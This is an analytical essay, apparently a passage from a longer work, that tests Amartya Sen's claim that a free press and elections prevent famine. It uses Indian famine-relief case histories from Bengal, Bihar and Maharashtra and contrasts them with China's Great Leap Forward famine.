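# Do a free press and elections prevent famine? India, China and the flow of bad news

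## Sen's argument about famine, newspapers and elections

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist, has argued since the early 1980s that famine does not occur where newspapers are free and governments face elections. His main evidence is a contrast between India and China. Since independence in 1947, India has had no famine on the scale of those under British rule. China had what was probably the largest famine in recorded history between 1958 and 1961, when tens of millions died during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid collectivisation and industrialisation. Sen, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Science in 1998, has also written on poverty, gender inequality and collective choice, but according to Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, he is best known for his claim about famine.

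Sen also argues that the newspapers and elections that protect Indians from famine have done little about the ordinary hunger that shortens their lives, and that Communist China did far better against this kind of hunger. People who quote his claim about famine often leave out this part of it.

### Famine, endemic hunger and entitlement

A famine is a sudden loss of access to food by many people that sharply raises the death rate. Endemic hunger is persistent undernourishment that raises sickness and death without a sudden crisis. The fullest statement of Sen's argument, written with the development economist Jean Drèze, depends on this distinction. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Drèze and Sen (1989) point out that a country can solve one problem and still have the other. The remedies also differ, because famine relief has to come fast and use existing shops and traders, while a government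 fighting endemic hunger can take years over land reform and new institutions.

Demographers measure a famine by its excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected from a stated baseline death rate. These include people who died of disease after hunger weakened them. Suppose a province of one million people normally loses 20 in every thousand a year, or 20,000 people, and 35,000 die in a year of crop failure. The excess is 15,000. But if the death rate had been falling and 12 per thousand is a better estimate for a normal year, the excess is 23,000. The choice of baseline matters for China, where the death rate had dropped below that of most poor countries before the famine began.

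Sen uses the term "entitlement" for the food that a person can command by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it by right. A landless labourer, for example, might earn enough each day to buy three kilos of rice. If the fields flood and nobody in the district hires anyone for two months, he can starve even though the market in the nearest town is still full of rice, because he has nothing to exchange for it. He can also starve while employed if the price of rice triples and his wage stays the same, because he can then buy only one kilo a day to feed his family.

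A reviewer of Sen's book *Poverty and Famines*, writing in the London Review of Books in 1981, showed that how people fare in a famine depends heavily on the form their income takes. A sharecropper, who is paid with part of the crop, escapes the price rise that ruins the labourer but bears the loss when the harvest fails. The reviewer also noticed that Sen had redefined famine. The word ordinarily means a food shortage that starves people, but Sen used it for starvation whether or not food was short, since in several of the famines he studied the food supply had fallen only slightly or not at all. The reviewer treated this as a debating point and did not object. Critics of Sen's later claim about democracy have been less willing to overlook questions of definition.

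### India and China around 1950

India and China began their development plans in similar conditions. Drèze and Sen describe both as among the poorest countries in the world per head, with widespread hunger, high illiteracy and a life expectancy at birth not far from 40 years. These figures are rough, and Sen has used different ones. In a December 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, he put life expectancy in newly independent India at 33. In *Food and Freedom*, a lecture in Washington, Sen (1987) put it a little above 40 in both countries in the early 1950s. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in 1958 China produced about a fifth more per head than India. Their political systems were very different. India had an elected parliament, opposition parties that could win power in the states, and newspapers that attacked ministers. Prime minister Indira Gandhi suspended those freedoms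 during the "emergency" of 1975 to 1977, and voters removed her at the next election. In China, the Communist Party, which took power in 1949, allowed neither opposition parties nor an independent press.

### Two channels: information and incentive

The argument begins with how little it costs to prevent a famine. Famines normally strike much less than a tenth of the population, Hamilton explains in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*. Daniel (2005) estimates the cost in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a blog post otherwise critical of Sen's claim. The poorest tenth of a country may consume only 3 per cent of its national income. A famine takes away only part of that, so a government could restore the victims to their old standard of living with something like 1.5 per cent of national income.

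One of Daniel's readers, Conrad Barwa, replied that the money is easy to find but hard to deliver. He recalled Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister in the later 1980s, saying that only 10 to 15 per cent of what the state spent on the rural poor reached them. If 15 per cent got through, delivering relief worth 1.5 per cent of national income would cost 10 per cent of national income. Other readers thought that emergency supplies leak less than development money. Barwa thought they might leak more, citing earthquake relief that local politicians had tried to plunder. Either way, the low cost depends on an administration that can get wages or grain to the right people.

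A government will not necessarily pay to prevent a famine just because doing so is cheap. Rulers do not go hungry in a famine, so they need both news that other people are starving and a reason to care.

The information channel in Sen's argument is the role of a free press in telling the government and the public that people are starving. Without a free press, news from the villages travels up through officials who each have a superior to please. Drèze and Sen cite the Great Leap Forward, when local leaders exaggerated their harvests and hid their troubles until the national leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than existed. Acting on this belief, the state raised procurement, its compulsory purchase of grain from the countryside, from 17 per cent of output in 1957 to 28 per cent in 1959. Net cereal exports rose to 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, while the rural people who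 had grown the grain went hungry. A newspaper reporter with no superior in the party would have had less reason to repeat the inflated figures.

In the incentive channel, elections and opposition make inaction politically damaging to those in power. Sen argued in the New York Review of Books essay that if India had suffered even a fraction of the Chinese death toll, there would have been "a storm in the newspapers and a turmoil in the Indian parliament", and the government would almost certainly have had to resign. A government that expects this will act before many people die. The channel is therefore hard to study, because when it works, a relief programme follows a drought without mass deaths or a resignation.

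Famine victims are too few to threaten a government much with their votes alone, so the other nine-tenths of the population have to be angry on their behalf. In Hamilton's account of Sen, public argument creates that anger and a free press is essential to it, so the two channels overlap. The argument therefore depends on the majority caring about the victims. Scott Martens, another of Daniel's readers, observed that if 90 per cent of a population did not mind the other 10 per cent dying, democracy would not protect them. Sen wrote that a democratic government facing critics and elections "cannot help but make such an effort" to stop a famine. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) replies that this is partly an assumption about human motives and not a finding. A minister might instead blame the weather, dispute the death count, or count on the next election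 being four years away.

Still, the two channels are distinct, because a government may have one without the other. Mao said in 1962, when the party was reviewing the disaster, that without democracy "there can be no communication between top and bottom". Hamilton notes that Mao was thinking only of the information channel. He wanted better reports from below and did not intend to let anyone vote him out. A free press also does not always report correctly. Daniel mentions a case in Senegal where alarming local reports convinced the government that a famine was coming, and it later had to return the aid and apologise to the donors.

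### India: a relief procedure and a trigger

Drèze and Sen attribute India's record to the state, which began to reliably replace the incomes that rural people lost to droughts and floods. They explain this change by an administrative procedure and a political trigger. Droughts and floods still destroyed rural incomes somewhere in the country almost every year. Drèze and Sen reject the explanation that India grew more food. Food output rose after 1947, but so did the population. Output per head still seemed to be below its level in the late nineteenth century, when India had famines, and food consumption per head had hardly changed in forty years.

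The procedure is older than Indian democracy. In 1880 a Famine Commission under British rule recommended that each region have a written Famine Code. When famine threatened, officials would open public works and offer a job to anyone who asked, at a wage just sufficient to live on, and would give free relief to people who could not work. No administration could investigate the circumstances of millions of applicants, but the low wage largely limited the jobs to people in need, because few who had any alternative would do a day's hard labour for it. Officials usually paid in cash, expecting traders to bring in food once labourers had money to spend. In Sen's terms, the scheme restored entitlements and left the market to move most of the food. Independent India kept this design and added large public stocks of grain, which it sells in bad years to hold prices down. In the drought of 1987–88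 grain output per head fell by about 13 per cent, but grain prices rose by less than 10 per cent.

The codes explained how to recognise a famine, but their great weakness was that nobody was legally required to declare one. In 1943, while Bengal was starving, the province's governor told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because he would then have had to provide the relief. He had the information and a procedure to follow, but he did not have to answer to Bengali voters.

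After independence, India gained what Drèze and Sen call a triggering mechanism, the political pressure that sets a relief system in motion. When a harvest fails, opposition members raise it in the state assembly, reporters go to the district, and the victims protest and will vote. The party in power then finds it easier to open the relief works than to explain why it has not. The same pressure keeps the system ready between droughts.

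Comparing India before and after 1947 does not cleanly isolate the effect of democracy. Much of the procedure stayed the same while the politics changed, but grain stocks and price control also arrived after independence. Drèze and Sen themselves date the start of the decline in Indian famines to the first half of the twentieth century, when India was under colonial rule and voters could not remove the government in Delhi. That is hard to reconcile with Hamilton's statement that famines ended abruptly with democracy.

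Drèze and Sen's evidence from Africa gives some independent support to the idea that political pressure triggers famine relief. After the droughts of the early 1980s, aid agencies worked hard on formal early warning systems, and one survey counted 39 of them in the Sahel alone. Many tracked national food supplies, which is the wrong measure if people starve because they have lost their incomes. Drèze and Sen found that such systems had played little part in averting famine in Botswana, Cape Verde, Kenya and Zimbabwe. Botswana's government began its large relief operation in 1982, well before its own nutrition surveys showed any significant worsening. They argue that it acted because it had rivals, critics and demanding voters. They accept that relief can have other triggers, since even a fairly repressive government may fear unrest in a famine, and a ruling party committed to the poor may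 act out of conviction.

### China: food distribution without a trigger

By 1958 the Chinese state had the means to run a relief effort. It bought, stored, moved and rationed grain, and it controlled the food supply more tightly than any Indian government ever had. By 1960 output per head had fallen to 30 per cent below its 1956–57 level, but Drèze and Sen think the system could have spread the shortage in a way most people would have survived. No parliament, opposition party or newspaper could force the government to do so. For three years the leadership neither publicly admitted to a famine nor began an emergency programme.

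The parallel with India is looser than this suggests. Drèze and Sen concede that public distribution in the Chinese countryside broke down during the famine, so China did not have a sound relief system ready to use. The usual threat in India was a drought or a flood, which no minister had to defend, whereas the main cause in China was the government's own programme. To end the famine, Mao and his colleagues had to abandon a policy on which they had staked their authority, and a free press would find it harder to bring that about than to get relief works opened. India never attempted anything like the Great Leap Forward, so its record cannot show whether newspapers and opposition would have stopped such a campaign. Sen's defenders can make a different argument, which may be right, that an elected government would not have begun one.

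### Hunger that stays quiet

Sen's 1982 essay gave India's failures at least as much space as its successes. He estimated that at least a third of the rural population regularly ate too little. Landless labourers, who had also been the victims of earlier famines, were most at risk. India now kept them alive through droughts but left them hungry in between. Sen wrote that "persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system." It caused no market panic or mass starvation, so the government did not have to answer for it.

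Sen blamed the neglect on the power of an elite that included several million civil servants, commercial farmers, teachers and office workers as well as the rich. These people would not tolerate a famine, but they gave low priority to hunger they did not have to see. Poverty does not explain the neglect. Sri Lanka had roughly India's income and food supply per head and a similar political system, yet it subsidised rice and paid for extensive medical care. Life expectancy there was about 66 years, against 52 in India. The food subsidies cost no more than 5 per cent of national product, less than a year's growth in India at the time.

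Drèze and Sen add that a reporter can photograph a starvation death, whereas endemic hunger shows up as a somewhat higher death rate in a table. Neither journalists nor opposition politicians in India had found a way to make a scandal of endemic hunger, although by Drèze and Sen's calculation it killed more people every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine. Dan Banik, a scholar of starvation in India, made a similar observation in an interview that Kituuka (2010) reposted. He said that the bureaucracy responds well to a visible threat of famine, but that starvation "occurs in isolated areas and so isn't very visible", and that food crises that fell short of famine have killed many people since 1947. China had no free press to expose either famine or endemic hunger, but it reduced endemic hunger much faster than India did, which Drèze and Sen attribute to the ruling party's ideological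 commitment.

This raises the question of whether Indians would have been better off giving up their liberties for the food and clinics China provided. Sen thought the question badly posed. Indian voters, among the poorest in the world, had shown that they cared about liberty when they voted Indira Gandhi out, and China's famine of 1958 to 1961 had shown that a government nobody can remove doesn't guarantee food either. Sri Lanka may be a better answer than either of these points. It had both elections and long life expectancy, so democracy allowed India to neglect the hungry but did not require it to.

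### "Major", "substantial", "functioning"

Sen has changed the wording of the claim that made him famous several times. In 1982 he wrote only about India, which had had "no major famines" since independence. Drèze and Sen also wrote mainly about India and particular African countries. The general claim came later. In the article *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), reprinted by the American teachers' union AFT, Sen wrote that "no substantial famine" had ever occurred in any "independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". In the book *Development as Freedom*, published the same year, he dropped the word "substantial". As Daniel quotes the passage, Sen wrote that there had never been a famine in a "functioning democracy", and he gave post-independence India, Botswana and Zimbabwe as examples of poor countries. Later in the book he referred to a functioning multiparty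 democracy, and in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he again wrote of "major famines". A scholarly abstract from that year, reproduced in the blog post *Democracy might not prevent famine after all* (2009), called the assertion one of the most cited in modern famine theory before setting out to question it.

Daniel charges that the proposition "has been cunningly constructed so as to have no counterexamples". If a democracy has a famine, a defender can answer that the famine was not substantial or that the democracy was not functioning. One of Daniel's readers said outright that any country with a famine is for that reason not a functioning democracy. That definition makes the claim true whatever happens, so the claim gives no information about the world.

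The charge is stronger against some qualifiers than others. It is weak against "relatively free press" and "multiparty", because these describe the two things that are supposed to prevent famine, and an observer can check both before any crop fails. "Major" and "substantial" are vague, but a critic and a defender could agree in advance on a threshold of excess deaths. "Independent" has a rationale, since it excludes colonies such as Bengal, where the government did not answer to the people it ruled. It is harder to justify excluding Ireland in the 1840s, which sent elected members to the parliament in London, though few Irishmen had the vote. A defender could not easily justify this exclusion by saying that the Irish were too small a part of the United Kingdom to frighten its government, because the victims of almost any famine are a small part of the electorate, and the incentive channel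 is supposed to work regardless.

The main problem with Sen's claim is the word "functioning", because he gave no test for it that is separate from the outcome. His list includes Zimbabwe, which Daniel describes as a one-party state from 1988 to 1999. Either the standard for democracy was very low or, as the philosopher Chris Bertram suggested in reply, Sen had his facts wrong. If the low standard applies, the food crisis of 2002–03 was a test, and on Daniel's account Zimbabwe passed it because no mass starvation followed. Yet he credits the World Food Programme and a group of charities with averting the famine, while officials of the ruling party withheld food from their opponents. Sen had a different mechanism in mind. Daniel also counts only deaths from outright starvation and sets aside a "shocking increase in mortality rates" in the same years. Applying a definition of famine based on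 the death rate would first require working out how much of that increase came from lack of food.

Evidence could refute each version of Sen's claim if researchers classified a country by the press and elections it had in the year before the crisis, and defined a famine by its deaths.

| Version | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No major famine in India since independence (1982) | One famine in India after 1947 with excess deaths above a threshold fixed beforehand |
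| No substantial famine in an independent democracy with a relatively free press (1999) | One such famine in any self-governing country that had contested elections and critical newspapers the year before |
| No famine in a functioning democracy (1999) | Any sudden, food-related jump in deaths under an elected government, even in a small region, provided "functioning" has a test other than the absence of famine |
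| A free press and opposition bring relief sooner (the causal claim of 1989) | A series of comparable food crises in which democracies acted no sooner than dictatorships |
| A free press and elections tolerate quiet hunger (1982 and 1989) | Evidence that democracies reduce endemic hunger as dependably as they stop famines |

The causal claim deserves the most attention. The universal versions can be refuted by a single disputed death count or rescued by adding an adjective, while the causal version can survive an exception and still fail against a body of evidence. Daniel points out that Kenya, for long not a democracy, has a very good record of preventing famine. This doesn't contradict Sen, who never said that autocracies must starve their people, only that they lack one of the safeguards against famine. Daniel prefers to say that there is no excuse for famine under a government that cares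 about its population and controls its territory. That is sound, but it doesn't explain what makes a government care, which Sen was trying to answer.

### Four steps at which feedback can fail

Information and incentive can be divided further into four steps, which are not Sen's but make it easier to see what a piece of evidence bears on. Someone has to notice that a policy is causing harm, the news has to reach the people who decide, they have to believe it, and they have to correct the policy in time to save lives. A failure at any of these steps is a feedback failure.

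Peasants and commune officials in China must have noticed that people were starving. In Sen's account, the failure came afterward, as lower officials reported to their superiors. But the three years of inaction could have had other causes. Perhaps accurate reports did reach Beijing, and the leaders dismissed them as sabotage or as excuses from lazy cadres. Perhaps the leaders believed the reports and continued their policies anyway. A free press works well against blocked reports. It helps somewhat with disbelief, because several newspapers that agree are harder to dismiss than one nervous subordinate. If leaders believe the reports and do not care, probably only the threat of losing power would help. The lesson of the famine depends on which of these happened, and only archives can show that.

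Other cases fail at different steps. The governor of Bengal knew about the famine and believed the reports, but did not act. News of endemic hunger in India has passed the first three steps for decades, in surveys that ministers read and do not dispute, but it stops at the fourth. In Senegal the government believed bad news too readily, so a system that carries such news quickly also needs some way of checking it. In India's averted famines, the states did open relief works, often in time, but it is still unsettled whether newspapers and opposition parties made them do it.

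## Case histories of famine threats in India

### How the Famine Codes worked

Before the 1880s, famine relief in British India usually began after starving people had reached the towns. Villagers left home to look for food and died along the roads. Officials who came across them made a survey and opened a relief work, generally too late. The Famine Commission of 1880 described this sequence and intended its famine codes to let district officers act while people were still at home and strong enough to work. *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze 1988) follows these codes from the commission's report to the droughts of the 1970s.

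The codes required officers to watch, even in ordinary years, for failed crops, rising grain prices, unusual migration and households selling their possessions. If the signs were unclear, officers could open test works on the same low-wage terms as full relief works. A large turnout meant that the district needed the full works, and free relief for people who could not labour. Other chapters covered poorhouses, kitchens for children, fodder for cattle and the duties of police and doctors.

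The British settled on labour as the test of need after trying several others. They had offered relief only at distant places, or only to people who moved into a poorhouse, on the theory that nobody would accept such terms unless desperate. But many people would not leave their villages until they were already very weak, and some died rather than go. Officials also tried handing out cooked meals, which many Hindus were reluctant to eat if people of another caste had prepared them. Labour close to home worked better. Attendance followed the wage so closely that a government could control the numbers on relief by changing it. But officials anxious to save money could cut the wage until it no longer fed a person doing heavy work. Drèze thinks low wages left people on the relief works too weak to resist epidemics in the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when the codes were already in force.

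### Bengal, 1943

Thomas Rutherford, the acting governor of Bengal, declined to declare a famine in 1943 because, he said, he did not have enough food to supply the rations that the province's famine code required. Drèze calls the decision deliberate and political, and thinks it may account for a large part of the deaths.

The code also fitted this famine badly, because its warning signs were mostly those of drought, and the monsoon had not failed in Bengal. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia* (1993), attributes the famine to a more complicated mixture of causes, including war and inflation. Ó Gráda (2007) notes in *The Ripple that Drowns* that it is still in dispute whether the food supply fell at all.

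Sen put the death toll at about three million, using figures for the western part of the province. Dyson later found monthly registration data for the whole province. Registered deaths rose from about 1.2 million a year in 1941–42 to 1.9 million in 1943 and 1.7 million in 1944. Sen had assumed that actual deaths were 1.51 times registered deaths, and applying his method to the new data with that correction gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million excess deaths. Allowing for the fall in the death rate before the famine raises the estimate to about 2.1 million.

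Wartime controls restricted what newspapers could print about the famine. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned daily in Calcutta, published photographs of people starving in the city's streets, and the famine became much harder to deny in Delhi and London. Relief improved after Archibald Wavell took over as viceroy in October and used the army to distribute food. According to *The Bengal Famine*, the official commission of inquiry criticised the governments in Calcutta, Delhi and London, and only Wavell's reputation remained intact.

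Sen's argument fits these events fairly well, though the governor cannot have learned much from the photographs. They informed people outside Bengal, who could then embarrass his superiors. Their effect is hard to judge because the new viceroy arrived only two months later. Bengal is also an imperfect example of unaccountable rule, because in 1943 it had an elected assembly and a cabinet of Indian ministers, and still no famine was declared. However, most adults could not vote, and the British kept the final say.

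### Bihar, 1966–67: the drought and the election

The most serious threat of famine after independence came when the rains failed in 1965 and 1966. India's grain output was nearly 20 per cent below its recent average in both years, and the government had almost no grain in store. Bihar, a very poor state of more than 50 million people, was among the worst hit. Its grain harvest in 1966–67 was 48 per cent of normal, and in the districts of Gaya, Patna, Palamau, Dhanbad and Hazaribagh it was less than 30 per cent.

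Imported wheat, mostly food aid from the United States, filled much of the gap. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, mentions accounts that put the shipments at a fifth of the American crop. President Lyndon Johnson released the grain in small instalments to press India to change its farm policy. Public sales of cereals in Bihar rose from 0.8 million tonnes in 1966 to 2.1 million in 1967, but Drèze calculates that the grain available per person still fell by about 30 per cent. Diet surveys in several parts of south Bihar found that people's daily intake had fallen from about 2,200 calories to about 1,200.

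A government policy probably made the shortage worse. The government had banned private grain trade between broad zones of the country so that it could more easily buy grain in surplus areas. Merchants therefore could not legally bring grain into Bihar, where by August 1967 coarse rice cost more than four times as much as in the northern state of Haryana.

Bihar's government declared a famine on 20 April 1967, according to the state's own famine report, though secondary accounts differ on the timing. This was about two months after the state election and two months before the monsoon, which makes relief works very difficult to run. The official criteria for a famine were that more than one per cent of the population had been on free relief for two months, prices were high and growing numbers were coming to the relief works. Two of these criteria depend on relief that has already begun, so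 a government that gave little relief could delay meeting the conditions that would oblige it to give more. Drèze finds that Bihar had met all three by late February, if not before.

Drawing on work by the political scientist Paul Brass, Drèze attributes the delay entirely to politics, specifically the February election and the quarrels between Bihar and the central government. Politicians at each level used the crisis against one another. Those who wanted grain from above described the drought as an unprecedented disaster, while the governments and agencies that would have to provide it were slow to accept its severity. Congress, the party that had governed Bihar since independence, lost its majority in the election, and the coalition that replaced it in March declared a famine. The election may therefore have caused the delay, because ministers about to face voters had a reason not to announce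 a famine, and then ended it, because their successors could blame the famine on them.

The date of the declaration mattered less than it might seem, because some relief had started earlier. Public works opened in October 1966, and by the spring the charity CARE and UNICEF were giving a daily school meal to about four million children and mothers. Most people surveyed in Bihar said November, December and January had been hard, but the number reporting hardship fell steeply from February, as relief expanded. If the government had followed the code promptly, it could have spared them much of that winter's hardship.

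### Bihar, 1966–67: counting the deaths

Newspapers and politicians could report starvation in Bihar freely, but the government could deny it. Officials recorded 2,353 alleged starvation deaths across India, almost half of them in Bihar. At one point the government admitted 217, then said these people had killed themselves by "voluntary starvation". Yet five patients died of famine oedema, a swelling caused by severe hunger, while under observation in hospital. The Jesuit priest Michael Windey, who had helped to organise relief in Palamau, wrote a report that reached Indira Gandhi, who, according to Drèze, called it "too important to be disclosed". Drèze nevertheless thinks that arguments over starvation deaths were useful, because they gave the public something definite to press the government about.

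No one knows how many people died. About three-quarters of deaths in Bihar went unregistered in the 1960s, and Maharatna shows that the official death rates are unreliable. Registered deaths fell from 247,000 in 1966 to 193,000 in 1967, but the published death rate rose from 13.0 to 14.3 per thousand because officials divided the 1967 deaths by a population of 13.5 million, after using 19 million the year before. They may have left out places that sent in no returns.

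Applying such death rates to the whole state, with its 52.5 million people, gives very different estimates of excess deaths in 1967, depending on the baseline year and the set of rates used. The estimate is about 70,000 with 1966 as the baseline and about 137,000 with 1968, when the rate was 11.7. Drèze used slightly different rates, 13.9 for 1967 and 10.4 for 1968, which give about 184,000. With 1965 as the baseline, when the published rate was 16.0, there were no excess deaths.

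Infant mortality is a safer guide because it compares registered infant deaths with registered births and does not depend on the population figure. It hardly changed in Bihar as a whole, at 70 per thousand births in 1965, 74 in 1966 and 72 in 1967. Dyson finds little evidence of major excess mortality but concludes that the data are too weak to rule it out. In 1967, however, infant mortality was about 30 per cent above its earlier trend in Gaya and Palamau, while it was below trend in much of northern Bihar, where the harvest was less bad. This agrees with Drèze's view that relief did not reach the places that needed it most.

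Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own description, and that a free press and elections are therefore not enough to prevent one. He relies mainly on Drèze's evidence about food. Sen had described famine as a sudden collapse in what people eat that usually hits some groups much harder than others, and both were true of Bihar. In the worst-hit villages in May 1967, labourers were eating 1,210 calories a day and cultivators 1,840, a far wider gap than in the least affected villages.

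Myhrvold-Hanssen is right that Bihar had a famine if famine is defined by what people eat. If it is defined by a sharp rise in the death rate, the figures for the whole state do not support him, though those from Gaya and Palamau suggest that there may have been a local famine. In either case, Bihar's free press and contested election did not bring prompt relief.

### Maharashtra, 1970–73

Maharashtra, the western state that includes Bombay, had three droughts in a row, and the final harvest was about as bad as Bihar's. Drèze considers the relief effort there India's real success.

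| | Bihar, 1966–67 | Maharashtra, 1972–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest, as a share of an earlier year's | 48 per cent | 47 per cent |
| People on relief works at the peak | about 0.7 million | about 5 million |
| Young children in badly hit areas with no clinical sign of malnutrition | 38 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Excess deaths | unknown | about 70,000 to 133,000 |

The state opened public works to anyone who came and paid them in cash, as the codes prescribed. On an average day from January to September 1973, the works employed just over 6 per cent of the population, and nearly one person in five in the districts of Bhir and Osmanabad. The nutrition figures for Maharashtra and Bihar are not perfectly comparable, because the Maharashtra survey covered the children of people on relief works, whereas the Bihar one sampled households at random. But visitors to Maharashtra did not describe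 the emaciation that many had seen in Bihar.

The wages would have been of little use without food to buy. The government had again banned private grain trade between states. It had promised to supply the shortfall through ration shops, at 12 kilos per person a month, but delivered less than 4. Smugglers seem to have made up much of the difference. Drèze compares official food supplies with what households told survey-takers they had eaten and finds a gap of around 2.5 million tonnes, most of which he attributes to illegal trade. Former district officials told him that they had encouraged it. One had expected food riots and, with the stationmaster's help, had seized a consignment of government grain bound by rail for another state.

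In the ten worst-hit districts, people still ate 15 to 20 per cent less grain than usual, but rich and poor shared the loss fairly evenly. If the poorest third had borne all of it, the death toll could have been catastrophic.

Death records do not support Drèze's statement that mortality "rose little if at all". Maharatna makes two estimates of the extra deaths. The simpler one uses a sample survey of births and deaths, which gave a death rate of 13.6 per thousand in 1973 and an average of 12.2 for the years on either side. In a population of 50.4 million, the difference comes to about 70,000 deaths. The other estimate uses registered deaths and allows for the earlier fall in mortality. On the earlier trend, the registered rate should have been 9.5 per thousand in 1972 and 8.8 in 1973, but it was 9.9 and 10.5. The differences add up to 2.1 per thousand. After correcting for unregistered deaths,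 this gives about 133,000 extra deaths over the two years, close to Dyson's figure of 130,000.

Death rates rose most in the eastern districts, even though harvests had held up better there. In 1973 they were about 25 per cent above trend in the east and only 10 per cent above it in the drought zone. One explanation is that relief worked where the state concentrated it. Another is that hungry people walked east in search of work and died there, which would make the drought districts look healthier than they were. Maharatna thinks both may be true. Most of the excess deaths came after the rains returned in July, and the state had cut back the relief works sharply by October.

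If there were about 130,000 excess deaths, Maharashtra lost between two and three people in every thousand, compared with roughly 35 in Bengal thirty years earlier. Relief on this scale probably saved a great many lives. But Maharashtra's losses were not negligible. Whether they contradict the claim that India has had no major famine since independence depends on what counts as major, and Sen never gave a threshold.

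### Why famine was already rare before 1947

The main rival to Sen's explanation starts from the decline of famine under colonial rule, which Drèze and Sen themselves acknowledge. After the famine of 1907–08, India had no famine of comparable scale until Bengal in 1943. Mortality was very high in 1918, but mainly because of influenza. Maharatna finds that excess deaths were already tending to fall over the four great famines between 1876 and 1908.

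More food explains neither this decline nor the record after 1947. By the official figures, grain output per head fell by about a third between the mid-1890s and the years around the Second World War. The economic historian Alan Heston doubted those figures, but even in his more favourable estimates, grain output grew more slowly than the population after 1920.

Railways are a better candidate explanation. Before they came, grain might sell for four rupees in one market and a rupee and a half in another less than thirty miles away, with no road between them. The Famine Commission of 1880 estimated that carts could bring food to a famine district from at most 100 miles away, and trains from more than 2,000. But the grain went only to people who could pay for it, and merchants also used the railways to carry grain out of hungry districts for export. The network was already extensive in 1896–97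 and 1899–1900, when India had two of its worst famines.

Relief under the codes provided wages, which the railways could not. From 1880 to 1896, and again after 1900, officials dealt with many local crop failures without mass deaths. In 1905–06 crops failed on more than half of the sown area in parts of Bombay Presidency, the province from which much of Maharashtra was later formed, and output was about a quarter of normal. The death rate there fell from over 40 per thousand in 1901–04 to 32 in 1905 and 35 in 1906. Maharatna attributes this partly to prompt and fairly generous relief. Dyson adds that hot, dry weather may have killed off the fleas that carried plague.

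So a colonial government could provide effective relief without facing an Indian electorate. Drèze finds that historians have not settled why it wanted to, and lists possible motives including land revenue, fear of disorder, humanitarian feeling and the administration's reputation with the British public. If British opinion was important, something like Sen's mechanism was already operating, with the pressure coming from Britain. The one great failure of these years, in 1943, came during wartime, when that pressure would have been weakest because London had other concerns and censors controlled the news.

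After 1947 the government also had more ways to help. It dropped the British policy of not interfering in the grain trade. Under that policy, the British had neither banned exports nor arranged imports in 1896–97, even as prices rose across India. When crops failed in 1965–67, more widely than at any time since 1899–1900, the state imported grain on a huge scale. By the drought of 1979–80 it could draw on its own stocks, partly to pay people on relief works, and Drèze remarks on how easily the country coped.

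Food aid, stocks and railways made relief possible but gave no one a reason to provide it, so they do not really compete with a free press and elections as explanations. The famine codes come closer to a competing explanation, since they specified when officials should act as well as how. Democracy probably made relief more reliable. A viceroy could let the codes lapse in a bad year without losing office, whereas an elected chief minister would be at greater risk. Famine had long been declining before 1947, so democracy is unlikely to have contributed much more than this.

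### Hunger that does not set off the alarm

India's relief system recognises drought more easily than other causes of hunger. Drèze counts Assam in 1974–75 as an obvious failure of relief, and notes that the traditional warning signs were unlikely to reveal the crisis because drought was not the cause. Assam had elections and newspapers at the time, but they did not make up for the missing signs. In Bengal, too, the photographs from Calcutta came months too late for many people.

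Reports of starvation have continued since 2000, usually of a few deaths in a poor district or a single household. In 2001, after successive droughts, villagers in Rajasthan were reported to be starving while public warehouses held far more grain than the government needed as a reserve. The People's Union for Civil Liberties petitioned the Supreme Court that April, arguing that the constitutional right to life includes a right to food, and that officials were breaking the government's own rules by letting grain rot.

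In November 2001, before reaching a final judgment, the court turned the benefits of existing food programmes into legal entitlements and ordered the states to serve a cooked midday meal in government primary schools. It later appointed commissioners to check whether officials were obeying, and kept the case open for years. In 2013 parliament passed a law that entitled about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain.

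Individual deaths from hunger still occur, and officials often dispute the cause. In 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the eastern state of Jharkhand after her family had lost its ration card. Her mother said she had starved, but officials said she had died of malaria. Such deaths seldom threaten a government, because officials can attribute each one to a clerical error or an illness.

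The right-to-food case gives some support to the information channel, because it began with news of hunger that activists and reporters were free to publish. The incentive channel had less effect, since voters had not forced ministers to open the warehouses and the first binding orders came from unelected judges.

### What case histories can and cannot establish

The Indian cases are good evidence against the strongest versions of Sen's claim. Ministers in Bihar put off declaring a famine despite facing an election and a free press, and officials in colonial Bombay gave effective relief without answering to an Indian electorate. Case histories can also show where a delay occurred. Bengal's government knew that people were starving and did not act, while in Bihar much of the difficulty was getting other governments to accept how serious the shortage was.

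The cases of Bihar and Maharashtra are weak evidence of how far a free press and elections help. The two states had the same constitution and similar press freedom, yet Maharashtra employed about seven times as many people on relief works. Maharashtra was richer, with better transport and larger cities. Its drought built up over three years, so officials had more time, and they could learn from Bihar's recent experience. Any of these differences might account for the better result. The motives Drèze heard about in Maharashtra are also ambiguous, since the officials who tolerated smuggling were often afraid of riots, and a dictator's officials may fear riots too.

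Historians have also written mostly about famous crises. Many state governments must have dealt with a drought early, or neglected one, without leaving much of a record. Testing whether newspapers and close elections bring relief sooner requires comparing many states over many years, including uneventful ones, as the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess later did for India.

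## Archives and censuses on the Great Leap Forward famine

In 1969 Dwight Perkins, a Harvard specialist on the Chinese economy, wrote that rationing and railways had brought China through three poor harvests with few if any people starving outright. Other Western observers thought the same, according to Ó Gráda. China's statistical bureau released the death rates and detailed census results only in the early 1980s, and historians and journalists began publishing from internal party records in the mid-1990s, as Garnaut recounts in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014). India's droughts left a public record of newspaper reports, relief statistics and quarrels between politicians. For China, historians have to work from figures officials falsified at the time and reports officials wrote afterwards, often to decide which local cadres (party officials) to blame.

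### Communes and inflated harvests

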